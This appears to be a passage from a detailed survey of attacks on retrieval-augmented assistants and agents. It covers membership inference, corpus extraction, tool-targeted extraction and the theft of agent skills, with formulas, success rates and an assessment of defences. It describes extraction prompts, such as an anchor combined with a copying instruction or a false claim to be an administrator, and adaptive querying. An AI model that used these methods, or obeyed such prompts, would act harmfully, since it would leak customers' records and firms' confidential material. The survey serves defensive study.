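Most of these papers report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the score threshold changes. It equals the probability that a random document from the corpus scores higher than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

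The AUC covers every possible pass mark, including ones that would produce far too many false alarms. Researchers therefore often also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. This is the share of documents in the corpus that the test correctly flags when the pass mark is high enough to limit false alarms to, say, 1% of absent documents.

| Attack and target model | Queries per document | Access needed beyond final answers | AUC | True-positive rate |
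|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCMI, Flan-T5 | 2 | Token probabilities and a sample of the corpus | 0.974 | Not given |
| DCMI, Llama 2 | 2 | None | 0.753 | Not given |
| BudgetLeak with a replica, Llama 3 | 14 | Control of answer length, knowledge of the system's design, similar documents | 0.997 | 42.9% at 0.1% false positives |
| BudgetLeak without a replica, Llama 3 | 14 | Control of answer length | 0.978 | 18.5% at 0.1% false positives |
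| MEntA, best AUC (Phi-4) | 5 | None | 0.991 | 90.6% at 1% false positives |
| MEntA, worst AUC (Gemma 2) | 5 | None | 0.757 | 33.2% at 1% false positives |

The best-known DCMI result, an AUC of 97.42% and an accuracy of 94.35%, is for an attacker with much more than black-box access. When Gao and colleagues let the attacker see only final answers, accuracy averaged about 69% across five RAG designs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tested the black-box attack on medical conversations loaded into two widely available RAG platforms, and it was right 62% of the time on Dify and 74% on MaxKB.

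BudgetLeak's results also depend on the attacker being able to set a maximum answer length, which developers can often do but customers using a chat window usually can't. Customers could ask for a ten-word reply instead, but Li and colleagues did not test this. The attack's AUC can also stay high when it detects few documents at a low false-positive rate. On a collection of web-search questions, reducing the number of queries from 14 to three lowered the AUC only from 0.980 to 0.974, but the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives fell from 11.5% to 1.3%. These true-positive rates are uncertain because the test included only 1,000 documents that were not in the corpus, so 0.1% false positives means a single document.

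MEntA's main advantage over the Interrogation Attack is that it needs fewer queries. The Interrogation Attack was designed for 30 questions. When Nguyen and colleagues gave both attacks five, in 11 of 12 tests the Interrogation Attack detected none of the documents that were in the corpus at a 1% false-positive rate. MEntA detected 54% on average. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, which used 30 questions with the same four language models and three document collections, the Interrogation Attack detected 62% on average. The 54% and 62% figures are only roughly comparable, because the two studies used different retrievers and only Naseh and colleagues reworded the queries.

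These rates can still mislead an attacker who has many candidates. Suppose someone has 1,000 documents, 10 of which are in the corpus, and a test with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The test correctly flags 6 of the 10 present documents. It also flags about 10 of the 990 absent ones, so only about 38% of its positives are right. In general, if π is the share of candidates in the corpus, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of positives that are right is

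tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

In the experiments, half of the candidate documents were in the corpus. With that mix, 98% of the same test's positive results would be correct. A positive result is therefore much more reliable for an attacker who has one document and good reason to expect it in the corpus than for one who searches through a large pile of candidates.

Some of the published pass marks are too low for a large search. In one version of DCMI, Gao and colleagues set the mark at the upper quartile of scores for documents they know are absent. About a quarter of absent documents will score above that, which would produce nearly 250 false alarms in the example. BudgetLeak's version without a replica assumes that the candidates divide naturally into present and absent. If only 1% are present, the two groups it finds may reflect something else, such as topic. A large search is also conspicuous,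 because testing 1,000 candidates takes 5,000 queries with MEntA and 30,000 with the Interrogation Attack.

### Sources of error

Near-duplicates are likely to cause more false alarms in a company than in these experiments. Naseh and colleagues removed documents almost identical to those they had classed as absent, since otherwise an "absent" document would effectively be in the corpus. Even then, the retriever returned the same similar document for all 30 questions about one absent document. A company may keep several versions of a policy, many contracts based on one template, and thousands of similar refund cases. At the shop, a positive result for an old refund procedure might mean only that the current version shares most of its text. The former employee would have to ask about the details most likely to have changed.

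A model may also answer from what it learned in training. Llama 3.1 correctly answered 23 of the 30 questions about one absent medical document without retrieving anything. Most of the experiments use public documents, many of them scientific or medical, which may have been in the models' training data. A model should already know fewer of the facts in a firm's private records, so this error may be less common there. None of the experiments used a firm's private corpus, so they do not show whether fewer such errors would make up for the greater number of near-duplicates.

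An experiment can exaggerate an attack's success if the present and absent documents differ in some other way. For example, if all the absent documents are newer, the attack may only be distinguishing old text from new. This has been a problem in research on training data. The experiments here mostly avoid it by randomly dividing a single collection into present and absent documents. Nguyen and colleagues also ran MEntA's questions with retrieval turned off, and the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, which is good evidence that the attack detects retrieval. An outsider targeting a real company cannot divide its corpus at random, so they have to find comparable documents elsewhere to set a threshold.

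The language models in these tests were fairly small, mostly with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Naseh and colleagues attribute many missed documents to models that failed to answer a question even when given the right text. Stronger models should make that mistake less often, which would help the attacker. However, they may also answer more questions from public knowledge, which would raise the scores of documents that are not in the corpus.

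### Defences and their costs

Many systems already reword a query before searching, which can disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording. Guan and colleagues found that rewording reduced the Interrogation Attack's accuracy from 98% to 80%, but Li and colleagues found almost no change in the attack's AUC.

The results for DCMI are even further apart. Rewording queries cut its AUC from 0.753 to 0.560, close to chance, in Gao and colleagues' test, but the AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.91 in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The rewording instructions may partly explain the gap. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to keep all technical terms, names and numbers unchanged, while Gao and colleagues rewrote queries in different styles, which could more easily blur the small difference between the original and altered versions. A company should therefore test the rewording it actually uses.

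Rewriting the answers can look more effective than it is. In Li and colleagues' tests, it reduced the Interrogation Attack's AUC from 0.820 to 0.490, mainly because the rewritten answers contained words like "Affirmative" and the attack's scoring program checked for "Yes". An attacker could easily fix that. The same defence barely affected BudgetLeak, whose AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.991.

Gao and colleagues had more success with a defence that changes the retrieved text. Before the model receives a document, another model reduces it to a list of entities and the relations between them. This removes most of the exact wording that DCMI relies on, and DCMI's AUC fell to 0.518. Instructing the model not to reveal its sources reduced the AUC only to 0.707. The researchers did not measure how much either defence harmed ordinary answers. For a refund agent, the list would have to preserve every condition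 and exception in a rule, or the agent might pay the wrong claims. Adding random noise to answers, a form of differential privacy, reduced MEntA's AUC by less than 0.08 in every test.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran two detectors on ordinary questions, which gives better evidence of how often detection causes false alarms. A detector based on a GPT-4 model flagged 3% to 15% of ordinary questions but only 6% to 26% of MEntA's. The other detector, Mirabel, looks for queries that are unusually similar to a single document. On one collection, it flagged 99% of MEntA's queries and 88% of ordinary ones. On another, it flagged ordinary questions more often than MEntA's, 52% against 45%. Mirabel's developers reported fewer false alarms on general-knowledge questions. Mirabel would be difficult to use in a support agent, because customers asking about a particular policy naturally send queries that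 closely match one document.

Naseh and colleagues argue that preventing the attack unavoidably conflicts with giving useful answers. To hide which documents are present, a system must either answer badly when it has the relevant document or answer well when it doesn't. Answering badly makes the corpus less useful, and a system that could answer well without the document would hardly need the corpus.

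The argument is strongest for documents that the system is supposed to discuss. The systems in these experiments answered any question they could. A refund agent has no need to answer customers' questions about internal procedures, so it could decline them all and lose little usefulness. It would have to decline in the same way whether or not the document existed, because refusing only when it found one would reveal that the document exists. Nguyen and colleagues suggest monitoring whole conversations and requiring stronger authentication when a user's questions keep retrieving the same document, but they did not test this.

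### Checks by rights holders

A publisher that suspects an AI company of indexing its articles without permission can use the same methods to investigate. Li and colleagues mention this use of BudgetLeak, and *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) compares its own detection method with baselines that include a membership inference attack.

A publisher can test its whole catalogue rather than rely on the result for any one article. If a test has a false-positive rate of 1%, a catalogue of 1,000 absent articles should produce about 10 positives. A result of 200 would be very hard to attribute to chance, but the articles could still be absent from the corpus. If a rival newspaper covered the same events and licensed its articles to the AI company, many of the publisher's articles might test positive because of the rival's text.

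The publisher can reduce this uncertainty by marking its collection before anyone copies it. *SentinelRAG* (2026) describes a method that adds documents about plausible but invented subjects, selected with a secret key. Since the invented facts appear nowhere else, a system that repeats them has almost certainly indexed the collection or a copy of it. Some earlier methods planted information about real people or things, which could end up in answers to ordinary questions about them. The *SentinelRAG* tests cover collections of 2,900 to 8.8 million documents. *Rent-a-RAG* (2026) instead proposes a watermark in the embedding space for auditing third-party RAG systems.

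Planted documents cannot reveal copying from before the publisher added them. A positive result also doesn't show that the copying was unauthorised, since the operator may have obtained the collection through a licensed distributor. Because a rights holder's questions look much like an attacker's, an operator that blocks membership inference will probably block these checks too.

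## Can an outsider copy the corpus by asking questions?

In knowledge extraction, unlike membership inference, the attacker starts without the documents and tries to rebuild the corpus from the system's answers. Coverage is the share of the corpus that the attacker recovers, and fidelity is how closely the recovered text matches the original.

The simplest target is an assistant that passes the user's question to the retriever nearly unchanged, because the attacker then largely controls the search. The attacker has less control over an agent that writes its own searches.

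### The two parts of an extraction query

An extraction query has to make the retriever return chunks that the attacker has not seen, and then make the model include them in its reply. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, divide the query into an anchor and an adversarial instruction. The anchor steers retrieval. At the refund shop, for example, a question about cracked kettles would bring back past cases involving kettles. The adversarial instruction tells the model to repeat the text in its context. The attacker changes the anchor with each query and keeps the instruction the same. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same pairing.

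An attack must both retrieve new chunks and get the model to copy them into its answers. Zhang and colleagues ran six published attacks with 200 queries each and found that multiplying the separate effects of these two parts gives a good estimate of the total leakage. On a collection of corporate emails, with GPT-5.1 writing the answers, the RAG-Thief attack retrieved 57.6% of the distinct chunks that 200 queries could have returned, but only 4.0% of its queries made the model copy anything, so it leaked 3.3%. The attack from *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) retrieved 85.7%, triggered copying with 99.0% of its queries and leaked 83.2%. The retrieval and leakage figures are shares of the most that 200 queries could return, not of the whole corpus.

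The same model therefore obeyed one attack almost always and the other almost never. Results also varied by model. On the same emails, the *Pirates of the RAG* attack leaked 88.3% with Gemini 3 Flash and 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3, while RAG-Thief leaked 64.4% with DeepSeek-V3. Across the 14 models in the study, those better at following instructions tended to leak more.

An attacker can also combine one attack's anchors with another's instruction. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) gave the *Pirates of the RAG* attack their own instruction and program for reading the replies. On one target, this cut the number of queries needed to copy half the corpus from 1,671 to 855. On another, the original attack needed 798 queries, while the modified one had still not copied half the corpus after 10,000.

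### From fixed questions to a loop

In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 230 old trivia questions as a fixed list of anchors. They added an instruction to copy the context and sent the questions to systems whose corpus was recent Wikipedia articles. The questions had little to do with the articles, but a retriever without a similarity cut-off returns its k best matches anyway. The models copied most of the text they received. Training a model to follow instructions made it far more likely to copy, and so did splitting documents at the ends of sentences, which is otherwise good practice.

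In March 2024, Qi and colleagues also attacked custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people build around their own files. With 100 queries, they copied 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) but only 3% of a 1,569,000-word corpus (about 47,000 words). Each query produced somewhat more text from the larger corpus, but the share was smaller because that corpus was 20 times the size of the book.

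Later attacks used each answer to choose the next query. Software splits the reply into chunks, discards those it already has, and builds a new anchor from the rest. RAG-Thief (late 2024, later renamed CopyBreakRAG) has the attacker's own language model write a plausible continuation of a stolen chunk, which becomes the next anchor. This works well for a book, where one passage leads to the next, but the queries can drift away from the corpus. *Pirates of the RAG* instead keeps a list of topics from earlier replies and uses them to form new queries, aiming to maximise its estimated coverage of the corpus.

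### How many queries a full copy takes

The refund agent's corpus has 10,000 chunks, and suppose that each query retrieves five. An attacker needs at least 10,000/5 = 2,000 queries to retrieve everything, and only if no chunk ever comes back twice. (If neighbouring chunks of long documents overlap by half, every second chunk holds nearly all the text, so the minimum for those documents is about half as high.)

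Now suppose each query returns five chunks at random, with every chunk equally likely. One query misses a given chunk with probability 1 − 5/10,000. In general, for a corpus of N chunks and Q queries, the expected coverage is

C = 1 − (1 − k/N)^Q

With 2,000 queries, C is about 63%. Repeats become more common as the attacker's collection grows, so reaching 95% takes about 6,000 queries and 99% about 9,200.

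Real retrieval is less even than this. A chunk is returned only if it is among the k closest to a query. General text about refunds is close to many queries, while text about an unusual customs form is close to very few. Near-duplicates also displace each other from the top k. If the shop has 300 similar cases about cracked kettles, most questions about kettles will return the same few, and the attacker has to guess a distinguishing detail to retrieve the others.

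Suppose half the chunks are easy to retrieve and account for 90% of retrievals. After 2,000 queries, the attacker has retrieved about 83% of the easy half but only 18% of the hard half, or 51% overall. Another 2,000 queries raise the total only to 65%, because most of them return easy chunks the attacker already has. An adaptive attacker tries to aim those later queries at the hard half.

### Choosing the next explicit query

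In explicit attacks such as RAG-Thief and *Pirates of the RAG*, the attacker openly asks the model to reproduce the retrieved text. Two explicit attacks from 2026 focus on choosing better anchors.

*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates which topics the corpus contains. It extracts keywords from the replies, groups them by meaning, and treats a larger group as a sign that more of the corpus concerns that topic. It picks one topic with a high estimate, then adds topics as different as possible from those already picked. It also lowers the weight of topics that keep coming up.

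On medical conversations with Llama 2 as the target model, the full attack recovered 574 distinct chunks in 250 queries. It recovered 461 with only the topic estimate and 450 with only the rule for spreading out. When Lyu and colleagues gave the attack the true topic distribution, it did only slightly better than with its own estimate, so a few hundred answers can reveal roughly what a corpus is about.

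SNAPRAG needs no language model on the attacker's side. Its software takes a stolen chunk and replaces some of its tokens to move the text's embedding away from the original chunk and from earlier variants. It uses the attacker's own embedding model to look for a text T that makes

(1/|S|) Σ cos(E(T), e), summed over every e in S,

as small as possible, where E(T) is the text's embedding and S is the set of embeddings to avoid. It first finds out how far it can move from the chunk, then makes six variants at different distances. The attacker sends the most distant variants of every chunk before trying closer ones. The software adds the copying instruction only when it sends a query, because including the same wording earlier would pull all the variants towards one another.

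Coşğun and colleagues tested SNAPRAG on five targets with 1,000 documents each. It copied between 68.5% and 79.3% of the corpus from the three targets on which it had 2,000 queries. It had only 1,000 queries on each of the other two but copied 92.1% and 96.9%. Those two retrieved ten documents per query, while the first three retrieved three or five.

The paper's best-known result is that SNAPRAG needed up to 6.77 times fewer queries than a rival attack to copy half a corpus. That figure comes from a collection of scientific papers, where SNAPRAG needed 208 queries and *Pirates of the RAG* needed 1,409. RAG-Thief needed only 411 on the same collection. Compared with the best rival on each target, SNAPRAG needed between 1.18 and 1.98 times fewer queries. Uniformly random retrieval would have reached half of the scientific papers in about 69 queries, so even SNAPRAG retrieved many documents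 repeatedly.

One of the targets had k = 5, like the refund agent, and SNAPRAG copied half of its corpus in 453 queries. If the number of queries grows in proportion to the corpus, copying half of the shop's 10,000 chunks would take about 4,500 queries, compared with 1,400 if each query retrieved chunks at random. This estimate is rough because the shop's thousands of similar cases could make copying harder.

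The attack is cheap. Coşğun and colleagues estimate that copying half of one of their corpora would cost $33 to $60 in fees at October 2026 prices for GPT-6 Astra. They did not attack that model, and their targets ran on small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their timings imply that each attack took about a day on two graphics processors.

They also report that SNAPRAG copied between 50.7% and 96.3% of the corpora when the targets used Llama Guard 3 as a defence. Llama Guard 3 is a content-moderation model that sorts text into categories such as hate and violent crime. It blocked 40.8% of the queries to a Wikipedia-based target but only 1.2% of those to the target with scientific papers. About half of the blocks on the Wikipedia target were for hate, perhaps because the retrieved passages described historical conflicts. The high extraction rates therefore show that general content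 moderation is a poor defence against copying, but not how SNAPRAG would do against a filter that looks for copied text.

### Copying through ordinary questions

In an implicit attack, the attacker asks normal-looking questions and collects facts from the answers rather than the documents' exact wording. The questions contain no copying instruction for a filter to detect, and the answers need not contain any long extract from a document.

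*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an implicit attack called IKEA. The attacker needs to know only the general topic of the corpus. A language model lists concepts related to the topic and writes a natural question about each one, such as how doctors diagnose genetic disorders. If the system refuses to answer or gives an unrelated reply, IKEA becomes less likely to choose similar concepts.

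After a useful answer, IKEA looks for a new concept nearby. If q is the last question, y is the answer and s is similarity, it chooses the concept w that has

the smallest s(w, q), subject to s(w, y) ≥ γ · s(q, y)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The new concept must stay reasonably close to the answer but be as far as possible from the question. If a question about a cracked kettle produces an answer that mentions a courier's damage report, the next question might be about couriers. IKEA stops following a line of questions when the system refuses to answer, or when a new question or answer is too similar to an earlier one.

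This method searches only near the last answer, so it can keep returning to the same area. *Connect the Dots* describes an attack called RAGCrawler that adds each answer to a graph of entities and their relations, then uses gaps in the graph to choose the next question. In the paper's example, a support assistant has revealed the software fix for two of three known faults. The graph is missing a fix for the third, so the attacker asks for one next.

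The paper also gives a mathematical argument for planning across the whole corpus. An attacker who could always choose the query with the largest expected number of new documents would achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected coverage of the best possible strategy with the same number of queries, because new queries add less as the collection grows. (The 63% for random retrieval at the refund shop comes from the same expression, but it is a share of the corpus.) A real attacker cannot see which documents the system retrieved, so RAGCrawler uses the growth of its graph as a substitute, which the guarantee does not cover.

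Planning queries helps most after the easily found documents have been retrieved. On a collection of medical conversations, IKEA and RAGCrawler both covered half the corpus in about 210 queries, but reaching 70% took IKEA 1,231 queries and RAGCrawler 568. With GPT-4o-mini as the target model, the explicit attack RAG-Thief retrieved nothing that counted towards coverage, while RAGCrawler, an implicit attack, covered between 46.5% and 79.9% of each corpus. A language model screening for malicious intent flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's queries.

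The table gives the main results for the 2026 attacks. The IKEA figures come from *Connect the Dots*, which tested IKEA under the same conditions as RAGCrawler.

| Attack | Documents in corpus | k | Queries | Attacker's prior knowledge | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALDEN | Not given | 3 | 250 | Subject area | 574–711 distinct chunks | Over 99% word overlap with retrieved text |
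| SNAPRAG | 1,000 | 3–10 | 1,000–2,000 | None | 68.5–96.9% | Over 50% word overlap required for each document |
| IKEA | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | Topic | 46.1% on average | Average similarity of 0.559 |
| RAGCrawler | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | Topic | 66.8% on average | Average similarity of 0.605 |

With these settings, uniformly random retrieval would have found almost every document in the IKEA and RAGCrawler tests. RAGCrawler therefore missed a third of the documents because of uneven retrieval and refusals, not because it had too few queries. A larger k helps the attacker. On a collection of COVID-19 research, RAGCrawler's coverage rose from about 28% with k = 5 to more than 60% with k = 20.

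ALDEN's results do not give a coverage figure because Lyu and colleagues do not say how many chunks they indexed. With k = 3, 250 queries can return at most 750 chunks, so 711 distinct ones would be close to the limit. But they also report up to 1,714 leaked chunks, including repeats, which is more than the system could have retrieved. Their software may have split some chunks into several pieces, in which case the distinct count could also be too high.

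Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. On 1,000 scientific papers from the same collection, RAG-Thief covered 5.3% in *Connect the Dots* and 78.7% in Coşğun and colleagues' tests. Both teams used 1,000 queries, k = 10 and the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the target. They implemented the attack differently and counted coverage by slightly different rules, but the gap is so large that a new attack's lead over an old one may depend heavily on how well the researchers set up the old one.

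### What a coverage figure can hide

Most of these corpora are small. The largest test in *Connect the Dots* used 2,000 documents, while the imaginary shop has 10,000 chunks and a large company may have millions. The researchers checked that their samples covered the same range of subjects as the full collections, but random sampling also removes many near-duplicates, which probably makes the samples easier to explore.

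The coverage figures for IKEA and RAGCrawler count every document the system retrieved for a question it answered. If the model received ten documents and used two, all ten count as stolen. This can be misleading. In one test, the target reworded each query before searching, which removed RAG-Thief's copying instruction and should have made the attack much less effective at obtaining text. RAG-Thief's average coverage instead rose from 15% to 58%, because the system answered questions it had previously refused.

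Measuring exact copying can give much lower figures than measuring coverage. Coşğun and colleagues found that RAGCrawler covered between 38.4% and 84.1% of their five corpora but reproduced no more than 1% of the documents closely enough to count as copies. For SNAPRAG, coverage and copying differed by about one percentage point or less. Exact copying is too strict a test for an implicit attack, because a paraphrase can contain everything a competitor or fraudster wants.

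Paraphrases raise similarity scores but, as in membership inference, so can answers that are merely on the right subject. *Connect the Dots* compares each document with the most similar answer the attacker received. On one medical collection, RAG-Thief covered only 6.1% of the documents and still scored 0.451, while RAGCrawler covered 79.7% and scored 0.698. An attack could therefore get much of the score without retrieving the document. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, note that earlier attacks often fail to separate facts in the corpus from the rest of an answer.

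Even a word-for-word measure can miss an important error. SNAPRAG's test counts a document as copied if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.5. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. A copy of the shop's procedure that gave the refund limit as $2,000 instead of $200 would pass easily.

A more practical test is whether the stolen material can replace the original. *Connect the Dots* reports building replacement assistants from what each attack collected. Those built from RAGCrawler's material answered between 38% and 53% of the test questions and declined the rest. IKEA had covered 51.3% of the scientific papers, but the assistant built from its material answered fewer than 2% of the questions about them. For a medical collection, the assistant built from IKEA's material answered 42%, so coverage alone is a poor guide to how useful a stolen corpus will be.

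The value of a copy of the refund agent's corpus depends on which chunks it includes. Past cases are worth stealing in bulk because each may contain a different customer's details. When Lyu and colleagues used ALDEN to extract personal information from corporate emails, between 86% and 93% of its queries obtained some. But someone who copied every past case and the public refund policy would have 91% of the shop's corpus and still lack the internal procedures and the refund tool's action format. Those make up the other 900 chunks, which an attacker could in principle retrieve with 180 well-aimed queries. Finding only the $200 limit may take a single question about approval limits, if the retriever can search the procedures and the model repeats the retrieved text.

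## What changes when an agent decides what to look up?

Zang and colleagues describe two obstacles that an attacker faces when an agent chooses the tools and writes the searches.

An agent that chooses between tools may not search the corpus an attacker is after. Suppose the refund shop's agent has one tool for searching past cases and another for searching the public refund policy. An attacker who wants the past cases asks what happens when a kettle arrives cracked, and the agent looks up the policy instead. The answer is on topic but contains nothing from the past cases. If the agent uses both tools, the attacker cannot easily tell which parts of the answer came from the cases.

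The agent may also shorten the question. The attacker might describe a green enamel kettle with a chipped spout and a late delivery, hoping to retrieve an unusual case, and the agent might search for "damaged kettle". Ten varied questions can then become the same search and return the same five cases. Attacks such as IKEA then retrieve far fewer cases, because they depend on each new question producing a different search.

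An agent can also make extraction easier, because it may search several times to answer one question. Zang and colleagues found that agents which review and revise their own work sometimes leaked more than a simpler agent. They suggest that each revision gives the agent another chance to change its search and find something useful to the attacker.

### ToolSiphon

Zang and colleagues' own attack, ToolSiphon (August 2026), is designed to overcome both obstacles with black-box access. The attacker knows roughly what the target tool does and, in one version of the attack, also has rough descriptions of the agent's other tools. In the second version, the attacker lacks those descriptions, so a language model invents five plausible competing tools from the target's description.

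To reach the right tool, ToolSiphon looks for phrases that fit the target but not its competitors. It scores each phrase c in the target's description as

m(c) = s(c, d) − max s(c, g)

where s is similarity, d is the whole description, and the maximum is over every phrase g in the competitors' descriptions. At the shop, "refunds" would score badly because it fits both tools, while "how staff settled earlier claims" would score well. The attack builds its questions around the five best phrases.

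ToolSiphon takes short items from earlier answers, such as names, identifiers and field values, and puts them unchanged into the next question, because an agent is less likely to drop a name than a long description. Each answer supplies new items, so the attack can move from one record to the next. It changes direction when a group of items stops producing anything new.

The main tests used an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash with ten tools: the attacker's target, two similar tools and seven unrelated ones. The target held 200 records from one of six datasets, which included medical conversations, marketing emails and Chinese statutes. Two of the six target tools searched by meaning, two looked up database rows by approximate spelling, and two ranked documents by keyword. The attacker had 200 queries for each target.

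| Attack | Other tools' descriptions | Coverage | Match with original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSiphon | Known | 74.3% | 83.2% |
| ToolSiphon | Unknown | 66.3% | 76.7% |
| Best adapted baseline | Known | 47.0% | 50.2% |
| Best adapted baseline | Unknown | 42.2% | 44.7% |

The baseline is a version of IKEA with the same information about the tools. It found few new records after its first 50 to 70 queries, while ToolSiphon kept finding them.

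Coverage is measured more strictly here than in the earlier tests of IKEA and RAGCrawler, because a record counts only if GPT-5.4 judges that the attacker's copy preserves its core information. In a check against human experts on 400 pairs of texts, GPT-5.4 accepted 98.3% of the genuine recoveries and 2.4% of the others.

Zang and colleagues also removed each part of the attack in turn. The table gives the results for the medical conversations when the attacker knew the other tools' descriptions.

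| Version of ToolSiphon | Coverage | Match with original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 24% | 10% |
| Only the phrases that identify the tool | 28% | 81% |
| Only the items from earlier answers | 63% | 31% |
| Both | 82% | 87% |

The wording score is an average over everything the attack collected, so it falls when much of the material came from another tool. When the attack used only the identifying phrases, it found the right tool but kept retrieving the same records. Using only the items from earlier answers produced a wide range of text, but a lot of it was irrelevant.

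A further test supports the idea that agents discard complicated wording. The attack's coverage averaged 60% when the items went into the question unchanged, but only 20% when a language model elaborated on them first.

ToolSiphon's coverage usually fell as more of the tools resembled the target, but adding unrelated tools made little difference, even with 20 in total. The largest drop came from tools that had the same function as the target but differently worded descriptions and entirely different records. Replacing one of the two similar tools with such a tool cut coverage of the medical conversations from 82% to 47%, and replacing both cut it to 25%. These tools protect a particular source more than they protect the company, because an attacker who would accept any of the records can keep whatever comes back.

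### Larger sources and ordinary questions

The source held only 200 records, and the attacker had one query for each. When Zang and colleagues enlarged the source but kept the budget at 200 queries, coverage was stable up to 500 records and then fell gradually as the source grew to 1,000.

If coverage stays near 70%, the same 200 queries collect about 140 records from a source of 200 and 350 from a source of 500. The attack must therefore have wasted many of its queries on the smaller source. At the higher rate of 350 records per 200 queries, copying 70% of the refund shop's 9,000 past cases would take about 3,600 queries. The real number could be much larger because so many of the cases are alike.

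A company might hope to recognise an attacker by how much of the corpus their questions uncover. To compare the attack with normal use, Zang and colleagues gave the medical agent questions from two public collections, HealthQA and MedQA, and ordinary questions written by a language model.

| Questions | Number | Coverage | Match with original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 200 | 21% | 13% |
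| HealthQA | 200 | 24% | 13% |
| MedQA | 200 | 41% | 22% |
| MedQA | 1,000 | 53% | 21% |
| ToolSiphon, other tools known | 200 | 82% | 87% |

ToolSiphon uncovered twice as many records as the most productive ordinary questions did with the same budget, and even 1,000 of those questions uncovered fewer. They still recovered the core of about half the records, so a large group of honest users would together learn much of the corpus. The comparison used questions on many subjects, but a real customer usually asks about one problem, which should make a systematic attacker easier to distinguish from real customers.

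### What stopped ToolSiphon and what didn't

The attack's questions mostly look like requests for help. In one sample, the user describes urinary discomfort and asks for possible causes, reference examples and advice on preparing for an appointment. Blocking words such as "copy" and "repeat" therefore reduced the attack's coverage of the medical conversations only slightly, from 82% to 77%. A GPT-5.1 model that screened each query for signs of extraction did better but did not stop the attack. According to Zang and colleagues, this is because the attack's purpose becomes clear only from the sequence of questions.

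The most effective general defence was an instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to refuse extraction requests. It cut the share an attacker could copy from 82% to 58% for medical conversations, from 59% to 42% for marketing emails, and from 74% to 63% for statutes. The attack also worked on private agents with a similar instruction that the researchers built on three commercial platforms, GPTs, Coze and Dify.

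Access permissions had a much clearer effect. Zang and colleagues randomly labeled the records in each of three sources Normal, Plus or Pro, then attacked from accounts at each level. The tool checked the account and removed forbidden records before returning anything to the agent. ToolSiphon recovered no records above the account's level in any of the nine combinations they tested. Within the permitted levels, coverage averaged 68.6%, about the same as without permissions.

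The zeros are expected, since a model cannot repeat text that never reaches it. They depend on the tool enforcing the permissions, rather than on an instruction in the system prompt to respect them. The 68.6% shows the limit of this protection, since someone with permission to query a set of records can still copy most of it.

Many tools may lack such controls. The researchers had language models read the documentation of 4,626 tools that search or look up information, and for 56% of the tools it mentioned no permissions finer than access to the whole tool. A similar inspection of the code of 735 official Dify plugins found none in 76% of them. These shares could overstate the problem, because a company can add permissions in a database or another system that neither the documentation nor the plugin code describes.

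### Stealing a skill

A skill is an easier target than a collection of records. An attacker needs thousands of searches to extract 9,000 past cases, but the agent loads a skill's instructions all at once, so one answer can reveal them all.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, tested this with 120 prompts. They combined ten plain requests with three cover stories, such as an educational purpose or a claim to be an administrator, and two prompt structures (step-by-step instructions and invented examples of an agent complying). They targeted a popular skill that helps an agent find other skills, installing it in the coding agent OpenCode and trying five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tried each prompt up to three times and counted the best response.

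Plain requests obtained the complete instruction file 48% of the time on average, and asking the agent to proceed step by step raised this to 72%. Many of the other responses contained most of the file with small changes. No response from Codex, another coding agent, matched the file exactly, mainly because of stray encoding errors, but the word overlap was above 80% for most kinds of prompt.

The skill was public, and in these tests nobody had told the agent to keep it secret, so the high success rates show how agents behave by default rather than how well they protect confidential material. Wang and colleagues also tested three defences. A detector flagged all 120 attack prompts and none of 120 harmless ones, but a language model had written the harmless prompts to be plainly innocent, so real users might trigger more false alarms. A detailed confidentiality instruction stopped all complete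 copies but still let through paraphrases. An output filter also stopped complete copies, but a judge model estimated that the combination of cover story and structure that best resisted the filter still leaked 39% of the skill, down from 81%.

### Skills that companies want to protect

In *SEEK*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked 40 skills that came with eight platforms for science agents, which plan and run research analyses. Some of these platforms charge for access, so their owners have a reason to protect the skills.

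A single request for the full text extracted 26 of the 40 skills, including every skill on four platforms. A longer fixed prompt extracted 25. When the attacker had 20 rounds and could switch between known techniques based on how well each had worked, the total rose to 38. On the Biomni platform, neither single-prompt attack extracted any of the six skills, but the 20-round attack extracted all of them, so one refusal is weak evidence of safety.

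An attack succeeded if its score reached 0.7 out of 1. For five open-source platforms, the score combined word overlap, similarity of meaning and a judge model's estimate of leakage. For the three closed platforms, the researchers based the score on whether repeated answers agreed and how confident the agent said it was that the answer was right, without using the original text. They later checked the scores on two of those platforms against the original skills, and the two methods gave the same verdict in 73 of 84 cases. The closed-platform method could still count an attack as successful if the agent confidently invented the same instructions twice.

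The paper's own attack, SEEK, keeps notes on what the target has revealed and which approaches worked, and uses them to write its next question. In one example, the first answer gave only a skill's purpose and three methods it used. Later answers contradicted each other about the skill's description, so SEEK asked the agent which version was correct. By the fifth round, it had enough detail to ask for the whole file and get it. The repeated attack without these notes took eight rounds on the same skill.

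SEEK and the repeated attack both extracted all 12 targeted skills, six on each of two platforms. SEEK needed fewer rounds on average, 2.5 instead of 3.7 on one platform and 3.5 instead of 5.7 on the other. With so few skills and only one run of each attack, these differences could easily change in another trial.

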